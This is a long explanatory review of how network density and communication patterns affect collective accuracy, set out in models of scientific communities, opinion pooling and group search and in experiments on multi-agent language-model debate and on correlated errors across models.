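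Weatherall and colleagues compared two cases. In the harder one, B succeeds 55% of the time and each scientist runs five trials per round. About 41% of the results are then misleading, with more failures than successes, so the propagandist has plenty to pass on. Policy makers did better in this case when the scientists were fully connected and finished quickly. In the easier case, B succeeds 70% of the time and each scientist runs 20 trials per round, so fewer than 2% of the results are misleading. Here policy makers did better when the scientists were connected in a cycle, because the scientists took longer to finish and the policy makers had more time to learn from them. On a hard problem, sparse links among the scientists can therefore be better for the scientists but worse for the policy makers who learn from them.

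The more scientists a policy maker consulted, the harder the policy maker was to deceive, because a fuller sample diluted the evidence the propagandist had selected. Dense links had a similar benefit in Holman and Bruner's model, where honest reports also had to outweigh a biased source that reached everyone.

*How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025), a later extension of Zollman's model, found instead that a highly connected scientific network made the public less likely to favour the correct theory, as long as the agents were unbiased. Whether close contact among experts benefits their audience therefore depends on what else the audience hears and how it judges its sources.

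### What newer simulations add

Recent work has reproduced the original effect, though it is often small. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran 10,000 simulations on each of several networks, with ten trials per agent per round. Communities reached a wrong consensus only on the complete graph, in isolated cases and on the harder problems. The study attributes the absence of such errors on the other networks to the size of those networks, which fits the finding that large communities gain little from sparse links.

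It also found that a network can be too sparse. Its random graphs often broke into separate pieces, and a small piece could consist entirely of agents that initially preferred the known option. These agents never tested the alternative and could not receive results from outside. The largest connected piece reached the correct answer even when the community as a whole did not. In such a community, an added link can let an isolated group reach the correct answer when it otherwise never would.

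Two other models also favour limited communication. *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning* (2021) gave 100 agents noisy evidence about the state of the world. Fully connected populations settled fastest, but less connected ones often had a lower average error, especially when evidence arrived frequently. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) found that communities of 100 agents were most likely to agree on the truth with a moderate number of links and little clustering. These results make it less likely that the benefit of sparse links is limited to choices between two treatments, but they don't confirm Zollman's explanation, because the agents in these models form their beliefs by different rules.

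In his 2025 review, Zollman gives no single answer on whether more connections help, but he argues that models and experiments do seem to give robust conclusions once researchers specify the learning problem and some features of the community. He also warns that some social ways of preserving disagreement tend to divide a community into lasting camps.

### When to expect the effect

Apart from the separate advantage that sparse links can have when agents feel pressure to conform, the simulations give reason to expect the Zollman effect under these conditions:

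- Agents get evidence about an option only while someone is trying it.
- The options are hard to tell apart, because they differ little, each batch of evidence is small, or there are few agents.
- Agents nearly always choose the option that looks best to them, and a few bad results can change their minds.
- All sources report honestly and pass on unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.
- The graph is sparse but still connected, without isolated groups that never hear of a success elsewhere.
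- The community can afford to wait, and judges itself by its final answer more than by what it loses along the way.

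## Is a debate between language models like a scientific community?

In Zollman's model, agents learn about a treatment only while someone is using it. Most debates between language models have no equivalent, because they are closed-book. The agents answer an exam question from what their model learned in training, and between rounds they read one another's answers but run no experiments. Other teams can search the web, run code or carry out experiments as they go.

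| | Simulated scientists | Closed-book debate | Agents with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence each round | Results from new patients | None | Search results, test runs, measurements |
| What neighbours share | Raw results | Answers, usually with reasoning | Results, answers or both |
| How beliefs change | Bayes' rule | However the model responds to the prompt | However the model responds to the prompt |
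| Starting beliefs | Random, separate for each agent | Usually samples from one model | Usually samples from one model |

The most important difference is that agents in a closed-book debate gather no new evidence. Sparse links help the simulated scientists by keeping someone testing the better treatment, but the debating agents run no tests. An agent that drops a right answer stops passing it on, but any agent can work it out again because the question stays in every prompt. If sparse links help such a debate, they must do so in some other way, such as by slowing the spread of copied answers.

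Debating agents also share different information than scientists do. If a doctor reports that 480 of 1,000 patients recovered, every colleague can weigh that result. An agent that sees only the answer "595" can't tell how much work went into it. A closed-book debate is therefore closer to pooling, in which agents revise their beliefs by combining other agents' beliefs, without new evidence from the world.

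Most agents in a debate also send their reasoning, so the debate isn't pure pooling. In the debate about the gems, reading a correct calculation helped the mistaken agent fix its number of rubies. The calculation contained no new facts, and an ideal Bayesian would already have done it, but the agent had not. How much a debate can achieve beyond pooling depends on how well agents tell good reasoning from bad.

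Agents with tools can resemble the scientists much more closely. If each agent tests whichever explanation it currently believes, a team that agrees too early may never test the right one. But many tool results are decisive. A program usually either passes a test or fails it, and the Zollman effect disappears when options are that easy to tell apart. The closest match is a team that gathers noisy evidence and chooses what to test based on its current beliefs.

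### When agents answer in turn

In the simplest model of learning from others' conclusions, the information cascade, agents act one after another, and each sees what earlier agents concluded but not why. Suppose each agent has a private clue that points to the right one of two answers 60% of the time. Each agent chooses the answer with more evidence behind it, or follows its own clue if the evidence is tied. If the first two agents announce the same wrong answer, the third will repeat it even if its own clue is correct, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's announcement, since the third would have said the same with either clue. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and gives the same wrong answer, as does every agent after it.

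The group settles on the right answer only 69% of the time, however long the line is. A vote among seven agents that never communicated would be right 71% of the time. Every agent in the line reasons correctly, but the group makes no use of the later clues. Zollman compares this to a public goods problem, because listening to others helps each individual but harms the group. In laboratory experiments, groups of people lose information much as the model predicts, though some people help those behind them by trusting their own clue.

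A team of language models runs this risk if its agents answer in sequence and each reads all the earlier answers. The usual debate format avoids it in the first round, because all agents answer before they read each other's answers.

### When agents average their beliefs

In a debate, influence runs in both directions and over several rounds. The standard model of this is linear pooling, also called the DeGroot model. Each belief is a number, such as a probability, and in every round agent i replaces its own with a weighted average:

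b_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij × b_j(t).

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's belief, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours, and all agents have the same number of neighbours (a regular graph), then every initial belief has the same influence on the outcome. The complete graph and the cycle therefore reach the same consensus, the plain average of the initial beliefs, but at different speeds. The complete graph reaches it in one round. On a cycle of six agents, disagreement shrinks by about a third per round, and on a cycle of twenty it takes about 21 rounds to halve.

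The result does change when some agents have more links than others. In a six-agent star, the hub's initial belief ends up with a weight of 3/8 and every other agent's with 1/8. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of agents, (Σd)² / Σd², where d is the number of beliefs that an agent averages, including its own. This number is 4.6 for the star, 5.8 for the chain, and the full six for both the cycle and the complete graph. Under linear pooling, then, hubs make the team's estimate less accurate, but density by itself does not.

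Experiments with people support only part of this. Zollman reports that Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found group estimates biased towards the first guesses of well-connected people, as the model predicts. But Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015) found in one experiment that groups in a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones, made smaller errors than groups in a complete network. Linear pooling cannot explain that result, because under it the complete network should be among the most accurate.

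### When agents follow the majority

Many debates are about answers that agents cannot average, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. These debates can be modelled by repeated majority, in which each agent adopts the most common answer among itself and its neighbours. Suppose nine agents are arranged in a cycle, so that each has two neighbours, and they choose between a right answer (R) and a wrong one (W). The last agent in each row below is next to the first.

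| Starting answers | First vote | Cycle ends with | Complete graph ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R R R W W W W W | Wrong, 5 to 4 | R R R R W W W W W (vote wrong) | All W (vote wrong) |
| R W W R W W R R R | Right, 5 to 4 | R W W W W W R R R (vote wrong) | All R (vote right) |

In the first row, the four right agents keep their answer on the cycle because each has at least one right neighbour, but they all switch on the complete graph. The team's vote is wrong either way. In the second row, the fourth agent is right but has two wrong neighbours on the cycle, so it switches, and the right majority of five becomes a wrong majority. This doesn't happen on the complete graph because every agent can see that five of the nine are right.

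The cycle can also turn a wrong majority into a right one. It overturns the initial majority in 18 of the 512 possible starting patterns, nine in each direction. If agents are right more often than not, the nine harmful patterns occur more often than the nine helpful ones. The next table shows the outcomes when each agent independently has a 60% chance of starting out right.

| | No communication | Cycle | Complete graph |
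|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 73.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| All nine agents right | 1.0% | 29.9% | 73.3% |
| All nine agents wrong | 0.03% | 5.8% | 26.7% |

The three votes are almost equally accurate, yet the complete graph produces a unanimous wrong answer more than four times as often as the cycle. In this model, sparse links limit the spread of wrong answers but don't make the team's final answer more accurate.

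### Do language models average?

Several researchers have tested whether language models revise their views in the way these opinion models describe. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues gave 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash opposing or neutral positions on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. The agents exchanged messages for 80 rounds on graphs of different densities. Their disagreement shrank exponentially, faster on denser graphs, and the time it took to halve closely matched the averaging model's prediction.

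However, the averaging model failed to predict the agents' final opinions. When Yazici and colleagues sorted these into for, neutral and against, the model's predictions were right 32% of the time, about as good as guessing. The agents tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, and could do so even when most had started on the other side.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in groups of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. The error in the predicted average opinion fell by up to 88% when the equations included a constant pull towards one opinion, specific to the model and the topic. The fitted weight of this pull was between 0.17 and 0.37, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 for the neighbours' opinions. The pull may not be purely a built-in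 opinion, since the prompts and the method of scoring each message could contribute to it.

The averaging model fits better when agents have no prior opinion to return to. Liu and colleagues gave each agent a private, noisy estimate of an unknown number, and the predicted weighted average accounted for 74% of the variation in the teams' final estimates. However, their software used the same weights to decide which messages each agent saw, so the test is better evidence that agents average what they read than it is evidence of whom they choose to believe. The fit also depends on the language model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents closely followed the averaging model, but Mistral Large agents did not.

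Exam questions probably resemble the debates about Bitcoin more than the estimates of an unknown number, since a model usually starts with some idea of the answer. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) tested factual statements about which drugs treat which conditions. Over 1,280 simulations, the shape of the network changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on the overall consensus. Adding models with specialist training more than doubled the shift in consensus. On questions like these, the choice of models may matter more than the structure of the network.

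### A proof that debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues built a model of debate and proved that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change the agents' expected accuracy. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of marbles, with a different colour for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its colour's share of the marbles. After each round, the agent adds one marble of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

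Suppose five agents on a complete graph each start with six marbles for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be right. Adding three right marbles and two wrong ones gives nine and six, so the share of right marbles is still 0.6. The share rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if none are. Averaged over all possible rounds, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current one.

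The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds on a complete graph if all agents start identical and update in the same way. The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers and gives every answer the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it.

On sparser graphs, the condition can fail. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with one right marble and one wrong one. If only one agent answers correctly, the agent opposite doesn't see that answer and its belief drops to 1/5, while the other three drop to 2/5. The opposite agent's neighbours now have higher beliefs than it does, so its expected belief rises in the next round. Its neighbours' expected beliefs fall by the same total because they also read its answers.

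The average therefore stays the same, and for identical agents this holds for every graph. Before the debate starts, any answer an agent will read is as likely to be right as its own, so adding it to the urn doesn't change the agent's expected accuracy. The same argument applies to each later round, so under these assumptions density has no effect on how often the average agent is right.

Density does affect how much the agents' answers depend on one another, and this affects the accuracy of the vote. In the five-agent example, a vote among independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round on the complete graph, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 67.5% because all five agents have added the same marbles. The correlation between two agents' answers rises from 0 to 0.022, compared with an average of 0.009 on a five-agent cycle. In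 this model, sparse links therefore have a small advantage over dense ones, and no communication has a small advantage over both.

### What the experiments and the critics add

Choi and colleagues also ran debates among five agents on seven sets of questions. The table compares the average accuracy of a vote on the agents' first answers with that of a vote after two rounds of debate.

| Model | Independent vote | Cycle | Complete graph |
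|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 72.4% | 69.9% | 69.3% |

The independent vote was the most accurate method with both models, and the two graphs differed by less than a percentage point. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead over the complete graph came entirely from a set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the complete graph was ahead by 0.2 points. The accuracy of individual agents also changed between rounds in some cases, although the theorem suggests it should stay constant. Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, and Llama agents rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first round and the second.

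The scoring method can change whether voting or debate does better. When Choi and colleagues told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on school mathematics problems and debate scored 88.7%. When they used an earlier study's method of extracting answers from the text, voting scored 67.0% and debate scored 75.3%. Some of the reported gains from debate may therefore come from making answers easier for a program to read.

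Critics of the theorem mostly accept the proof and dispute its assumptions. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no fixed list of answers to count. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat the vote if the agents' responses include one that strongly fits the truth. The most important assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. When Choi and colleagues prevented agents from abandoning right answers, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Doing this requires knowing the answers, so it isn't possible in practice, but it shows how much a debate could gain if agents were less easily persuaded to give up right answers.

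In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to give right answers an advantage by training agents to state their confidence and take others' confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often, giving them more weight moves the team towards the truth. The researchers also start the debate with answers chosen for variety, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. Their proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed. This assumption could fail when agents simply follow the majority, because choosing for variety removes repeated answers, and the right answer may be the repeated one. In experiments on six sets of questions, the two methods together beat both ordinary debate and the vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also tries to give right answers an advantage, by training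 agents to criticise what they read.

Some models may have this advantage without special training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the theorem as a boundary case. The small model Qwen2.5-3B behaved as the theorem predicts and gained little from debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept improving on the vote. They explain the difference by whether agents can verify an answer that only a minority holds. Suppose one of four agents is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer. An agent that reads all four and has no prior preference will choose the right answer only if checking the reasoning outweighs the wrong answer's two extra votes.

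The size of the gain is less certain. Debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, while a vote on 20 independent answers, using about the same amount of computation, averaged 71.6%. A single set of 60 questions on moral judgement accounted for 2.5 points of that 3.2-point difference.

If correct reasoning is more persuasive than confident mistakes, dense links have an advantage that none of the pooling models include, because a single good argument reaches more agents. Dense links do more harm if confident mistakes are more persuasive. The theorem describes the case where the two are equally persuasive.

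### How many opinions does a team really have?

Copies of a language model have much less independence to protect than Zollman's simulated scientists do. The formula for the effective number of voters in a team of three extends to larger teams: N votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Six agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and no number of additional agents can bring the total above two.

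Suppose copies of one model answer questions without communicating. Each copy is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, and the copies that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. A single copy is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote among a very large number of copies is right on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The correlation between whether any two copies are correct is 0.375, which makes six copies equivalent to 2.1 independent votes. Limiting communication can't fix this, because the copies make the same mistake before reading each other's answers.

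Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error and deliberately included items that divide people.

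The pattern also appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Communication could therefore help a team a lot if its agents could recognise a correct minority answer, but it would not help if they followed the majority.

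*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were more correlated among the more accurate of 349 models on one public leaderboard. In a second collection of 71 models, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also share confident mistakes, but its comparison used only 46 science questions.

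An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this for 67 models. If they all fail on a fraction β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated β by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, β was close to zero, even when the underlying science questions were the same. Agents in a debate can sometimes exceed this limit, because they can write new answers after reading the old ones.

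The gain from mixing model families may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Across 15 models, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, based on simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. If both models accept 20% of false claims, this difference in correlation lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25%, the rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is gone. In the actual data, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.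 With a different type of classifier, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

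## What happens when networked agents must search for the answer?

When copies of one model answer an exam question, they all draw on the same training, so they have few independent opinions to combine. A search task can give them more to combine, because every attempt brings in new information. An agent that tries a delivery route learns how long it is, and agents that try different routes together learn more. But they may all settle on a fairly good route before any of them finds the best one.

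Researchers often model such problems as a landscape in which each position is a possible solution and its height is the payoff. If the landscape has a single peak, an agent that keeps walking uphill will reach the top. On a rugged landscape, which has many peaks, it can get stuck on a low one because every step away leads down.

### Fast networks and slow ones

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, an early version of their 2007 paper, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups in which less successful agents copied more successful ones. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better in the short run and worse in the long run.

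An invented example with two agents shows how this can happen. A low hill has steps with scores of 40 and 60, and a high hill has steps with scores of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100. Agent A starts at 40 on the low hill and agent B at 10 on the high one. In each round, an agent moves to the other's position if it can see that the score there is higher. Otherwise it moves one step up its own hill, if one is left.

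| Round | Payoffs of A and B, in contact throughout | Payoffs of A and B, in contact only after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 10 | 40, 10 |
| 1 | 60, 40 | 60, 20 |
| 2 | 60, 60 | 60, 40 |
| 3 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 |
| 4 | 60, 60 | 80, 100 |
| 5 | 60, 60 | 100, 100 |

The pair in constant contact is ahead for two rounds because B gains immediately by moving to A's hill. The pair then stays at 60 permanently because neither agent is left on the high hill to find out what is at the top.

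The payoffs here are exact, so luck does not affect the results, and B is correct that A's position is better than its own. Slow communication can therefore help a search even without the noisy evidence behind the Zollman effect. In both models, the group stops testing alternatives too early.

### Three experiments with people

Experiments on people searching in groups have given mixed results. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had participants guess numbers and showed them the scores of their neighbours in the network. Networks with cliques of nearby members did better when broad exploration helped, and networks with more long-range links did better when the problem needed less exploration. This roughly fits the simulations. Group members also tended to converge on similar solutions when an equally good alternative existed.

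Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a two-dimensional landscape for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone picked a point on the map, learned its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Groups whose networks had a shorter average path length earned more, even on complex landscapes, which is the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman had predicted. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes this set-up and reuses it with language models.

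The evidence is weaker than it appears from the number of games. He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of them and found that payoffs were 4.65 points lower for each extra step of path length. This result was statistically significant when they treated every game as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but not when they averaged the games on each of the eight networks (p = 0.082). Here p is the probability of finding a slope at least this far from zero if path length made no difference.

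Mason and Watts also kept density constant. Their eight networks each have 24 of the 120 possible links, a density of 1/5, and differ only in how those links are arranged. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, varied density. They ran data science competitions between teams of 10 or 20 people, connected either in a complete graph or in a ring where each person had four neighbours. The ring's density is 4/9 for ten people and 4/19 for twenty. They found that the team on the sparser network did significantly better in every trial. Their experiment is the most relevant of the three to the question of density, and it supports Lazer and Friedman.

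### How people copy, and how often

One proposed explanation for the disagreement is that a network's effect depends on how its members copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents on ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts. In each round, an agent chose a candidate from the solutions of a few contacts. Under the "best member" rule it chose the one with the highest payoff, and under the "conformity" rule it chose the most common one. The agent adopted the candidate if it had a higher payoff than the agent's current solution. Otherwise, the agent changed one element of its current solution and kept the change if that raised the payoff.

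On rugged landscapes, slow networks did better when agents copied the best member, and fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution. Copying the most common solution delays the spread of a new discovery. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents have found a better solution and an agent looks at three others at random. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three has it, but less than a 3% chance that at least two do, which would make it the most common. Agents that copy the most common solution therefore spend more time exploring on their own, and a fast network makes up for the delay. Agents that copy the best member already spread solutions quickly, and a fast network leaves them even less time to explore.

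Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that the people in Mason and Watts's experiment were conformists of this kind, because they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. But Barkoczi and Galesic say they don't know exactly which strategies those people used.

The simulations also distinguish how many contacts an agent has from how many it consults. On a complete graph, agents that looked at three others per round did better on complex problems than agents that looked at nine, whichever rule they followed. Designers may therefore be able to get the benefits of limited communication without removing any links, by limiting how many messages each agent reads at a time.

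In the model of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents can copy a neighbour's work, but they sometimes also combine their different perspectives to find solutions that none would have reached alone. A chain did better than the complete graph when agents mostly copied, and worse when they mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same agents working alone. Language models could do either. An agent that adopts an answer without checking it is copying, while the agent in the gem debate that used another's calculation to correct its number of rubies was doing something close to collaboration.

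Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied when people communicated instead of with whom. Groups of three had 17 rounds to look for the shortest route through 25 cities. In some groups, members saw one another's routes in every round, in others they saw them in every third round, and in the rest they never saw them.

| Contact | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
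|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the best route significantly more often than groups in constant contact, after adjustment for the difficulty of the map and other differences. They also found it more often than groups with no contact, but that difference could be due to chance. The average route was worse in the isolated groups, though, because members with poor routes had nobody to learn from. Occasional contact gave people time to explore and then let them share what they found. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most in the rounds with contact, apparently by picking up good stretches from routes that were worse overall.

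The advantage disappeared when Bernstein and colleagues let people reload their own best route with a click. People then explored less and stayed close to what had already worked, much as they did under constant contact. All three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 to 39% of trials.

### Sixteen copies of a language model

He and colleagues gave Mason and Watts's task to groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. The copies searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for 15 rounds, each trying to maximise its own total payoff. In every round, an agent's prompt listed all past choices and payoffs for itself and its three neighbours. The agents could not send messages, so they shared results but no reasoning, as the simulated scientists do.

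The researchers built 60 landscapes at three levels of difficulty. Each had one highest point, worth 100, and the harder ones also had three or eight lower peaks worth 70 to 85. Each type of agent played every landscape on all eight networks, for a total of 480 games. One version of the language model received a plain description of the task. Another also received a one-sentence instruction, in the first round only, to choose its first point at random.

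For comparison, He and colleagues also ran two search algorithms. Each fits a smooth surface to all the payoffs an agent has seen, estimates how uncertain the surface is at each point, and uses a formula to pick the most promising point to try next. The ranges in the table cover the three levels of difficulty, and a negative slope means groups earned more on networks with shorter paths.

| | Change in average payoff per extra step of path length | p | Payoff in the last round | Games in which someone found 99 or more | Moves close to a neighbour's last move |
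|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain prompt | −0.41 | 0.62 | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% |
| Language model, random first move | −1.37 | 0.003 | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% |
| Search algorithms | −1.26 and −0.99 | 0.005 and 0.026 | 97–100 | 91–99% | 75% and 74% |
| People, on other landscapes | −4.65 | 0.010 | not comparable | not comparable | 54% |

With random first moves, the language models did better on networks with shorter paths, as people had. The effect was small. Average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps, so the slope of −1.37 points per step implies a gap of about 2.3 points between the networks with the shortest and longest paths. Under the plain prompt, the slope was too close to zero to be evidence of an effect.

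The first move affected payoffs far more than the network did. Without an instruction to start at random, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Adding a sentence with that instruction raised their average payoff over the game by 9.44 points and their payoff in the last round by 6.53 points.

He and colleagues suggest that the shared starting point partly explains why the network made no difference under the plain prompt. That is plausible, but the data only weakly support it. The two slopes differ by 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.94 assuming they are independent, so the network could have had the same effect on both versions.

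### What is there for sparse links to protect?

Under the plain prompt, the agents all made the same first move, so they had none of the transient diversity that sparse links are supposed to preserve. On the hardest landscapes, about 5% of points score 80 or more. Sixteen random first moves have a 56% chance of hitting at least one of them, but sixteen moves to the same point have only about a 5% chance. When all the agents make the same move, each one then reads three reports that repeat its own result, so the reports add nothing, however the agents are linked.

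Even after a random start, the average distance between two agents' choices fell from around 50 grid units to 2 or 3 by the last round. Among people it fell from 43 to 10. Once most agents are in the same area, it hardly matters whose results they read, which helps explain why path length had no detectable effect on payoffs in the last round.

The copying rates in the table support the same conclusion, though they probably overstate how much the agents imitated one another. He and colleagues counted a move as copying if it landed within three grid units of any neighbour's previous choice. By that definition, two neighbours that stay at the same peak count as copying each other in every round, even if they reached it separately. The high rates are therefore partly a result of the agents' convergence as well as a cause of it.

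Among the search algorithms, agents that copied more also earned more, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation was 0.69 for people, 0.42 for language models with random first moves and 0.25 for those with the plain prompt. The language models often gathered in places that weren't especially good. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* finds that human groups do well in spatial search mainly because people preferentially copy those who are successful. If language models are poor at choosing what to copy, extra links give them more to copy without improving their choices.

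The results with random first moves also count against the idea that slow networks find better solutions. These agents did start with different information, and the faster networks still earned more. Lazer and Friedman predicted that fast networks would lead at first and then fall behind, especially on rugged landscapes. The early lead appeared in the payoffs over the whole game, but the fast networks had not fallen behind by the last round, when all the networks were about equal. Harder landscapes also did not significantly change the effect of path length for any type of agent.

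One reason may be that these agents could jump to any point on the grid, whereas the simulated agents in the older models changed their solutions one element at a time. An agent that can leave a lower peak in one move is less likely to get stuck there. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for a slow network to overtake a faster one, although most groups had stopped spreading out well before the end.

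None of this measures the effect of density, because He and colleagues used Mason and Watts's networks, so every agent had three neighbours in every game. That kept prompts the same length across networks, which makes the comparison of path lengths cleaner. On a complete graph, each agent would have read 15 histories instead of three, and the experiment doesn't show how it would have used them. He and colleagues also tested only one model with one prompt template, and they caution that other models may not start at the centre or copy as much.

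Intermittent contact can also keep agents apart for longer, but it may work less well for language models than it did for people. Stored routes removed the advantage of intermittent contact in Bernstein and colleagues' groups, and every prompt in this experiment similarly listed the agent's own best result so far.

### The closest test is missing

None of these experiments runs the closest test of the Zollman effect, which would put language models in the situation that Bala and Goyal described. Agents would choose between options of uncertain value and share noisy results with their neighbours, at different network densities. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) describes a game that varies the number of links in a similar choice, but the links show agents only what others chose, not what they earned.

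Its result would be hard to predict from the search experiment, because noise can separate agents that start out alike. Two agents that try the same point on a fixed landscape get the same payoff, but two doctors who give the same drug to different patients can get different results. Suppose ten copies of a model all begin with a credence of 0.6 that the new treatment is better, and it is. On a complete graph, they all see the same results, so if one gives up on the treatment, they all do. With small batches of patients, they give up in about two-thirds of runs, however many copies there are, because none is more optimistic than the rest. On a cycle, the copies would see different results and their credences would diverge, so some could go on testing after others had stopped. Sparse links might therefore help identical agents more than they helped Zollman's varied ones. If all the copies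 instead began with a credence below 0.5, none would ever try the new treatment, whatever the graph.

The outcome would also depend on how readily the models explore. Krishnamurthy and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that single language models do not reliably explore in such choices unless the prompt encourages it, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning. Such agents would meet one of the conditions for the Zollman effect. Later work by Zhang and others found that models with built-in reasoning explore about as much as people do when the payoffs stay fixed, which would weaken the effect.

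Such a test would be large but feasible. In Zollman's simulations with ten agents, the cycle was about ten percentage points ahead of the complete graph, at roughly 99% against 89%. An experiment would need about 85 runs on each graph to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each run lasted 1,000 rounds, the two graphs would take 1.7 million calls to the model, about 15 times as many as He and colleagues made for each version of their experiment. A larger difference between the treatments would shorten the runs, but it would also shrink the gap between the graphs.

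## Do sparser debates give more accurate answers?

When a debate question has a known answer, researchers can directly measure how removing links affects accuracy. Much of the work on sparse debate builds on a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, who compared teams of six agents on four graphs, from the complete graph (density 1) to the cycle (density 2/5).

### Six agents at four densities

Most of the agents were copies of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. They solved algebra problems from a collection called MATH and school arithmetic problems from another called GSM8K. Copies of the later GPT-4o answered mathematical questions about images. In two other tasks, GPT-3.5 and the small model Mistral 7B judged which of two replies people had found more helpful or less harmful. Experiments with GPT models used 100 questions each, and those with Mistral used 500. The table gives the percentage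 of correct answers.

| Task and model | Independent vote | Density 1 | Density 4/5 | Density 3/5 | Density 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
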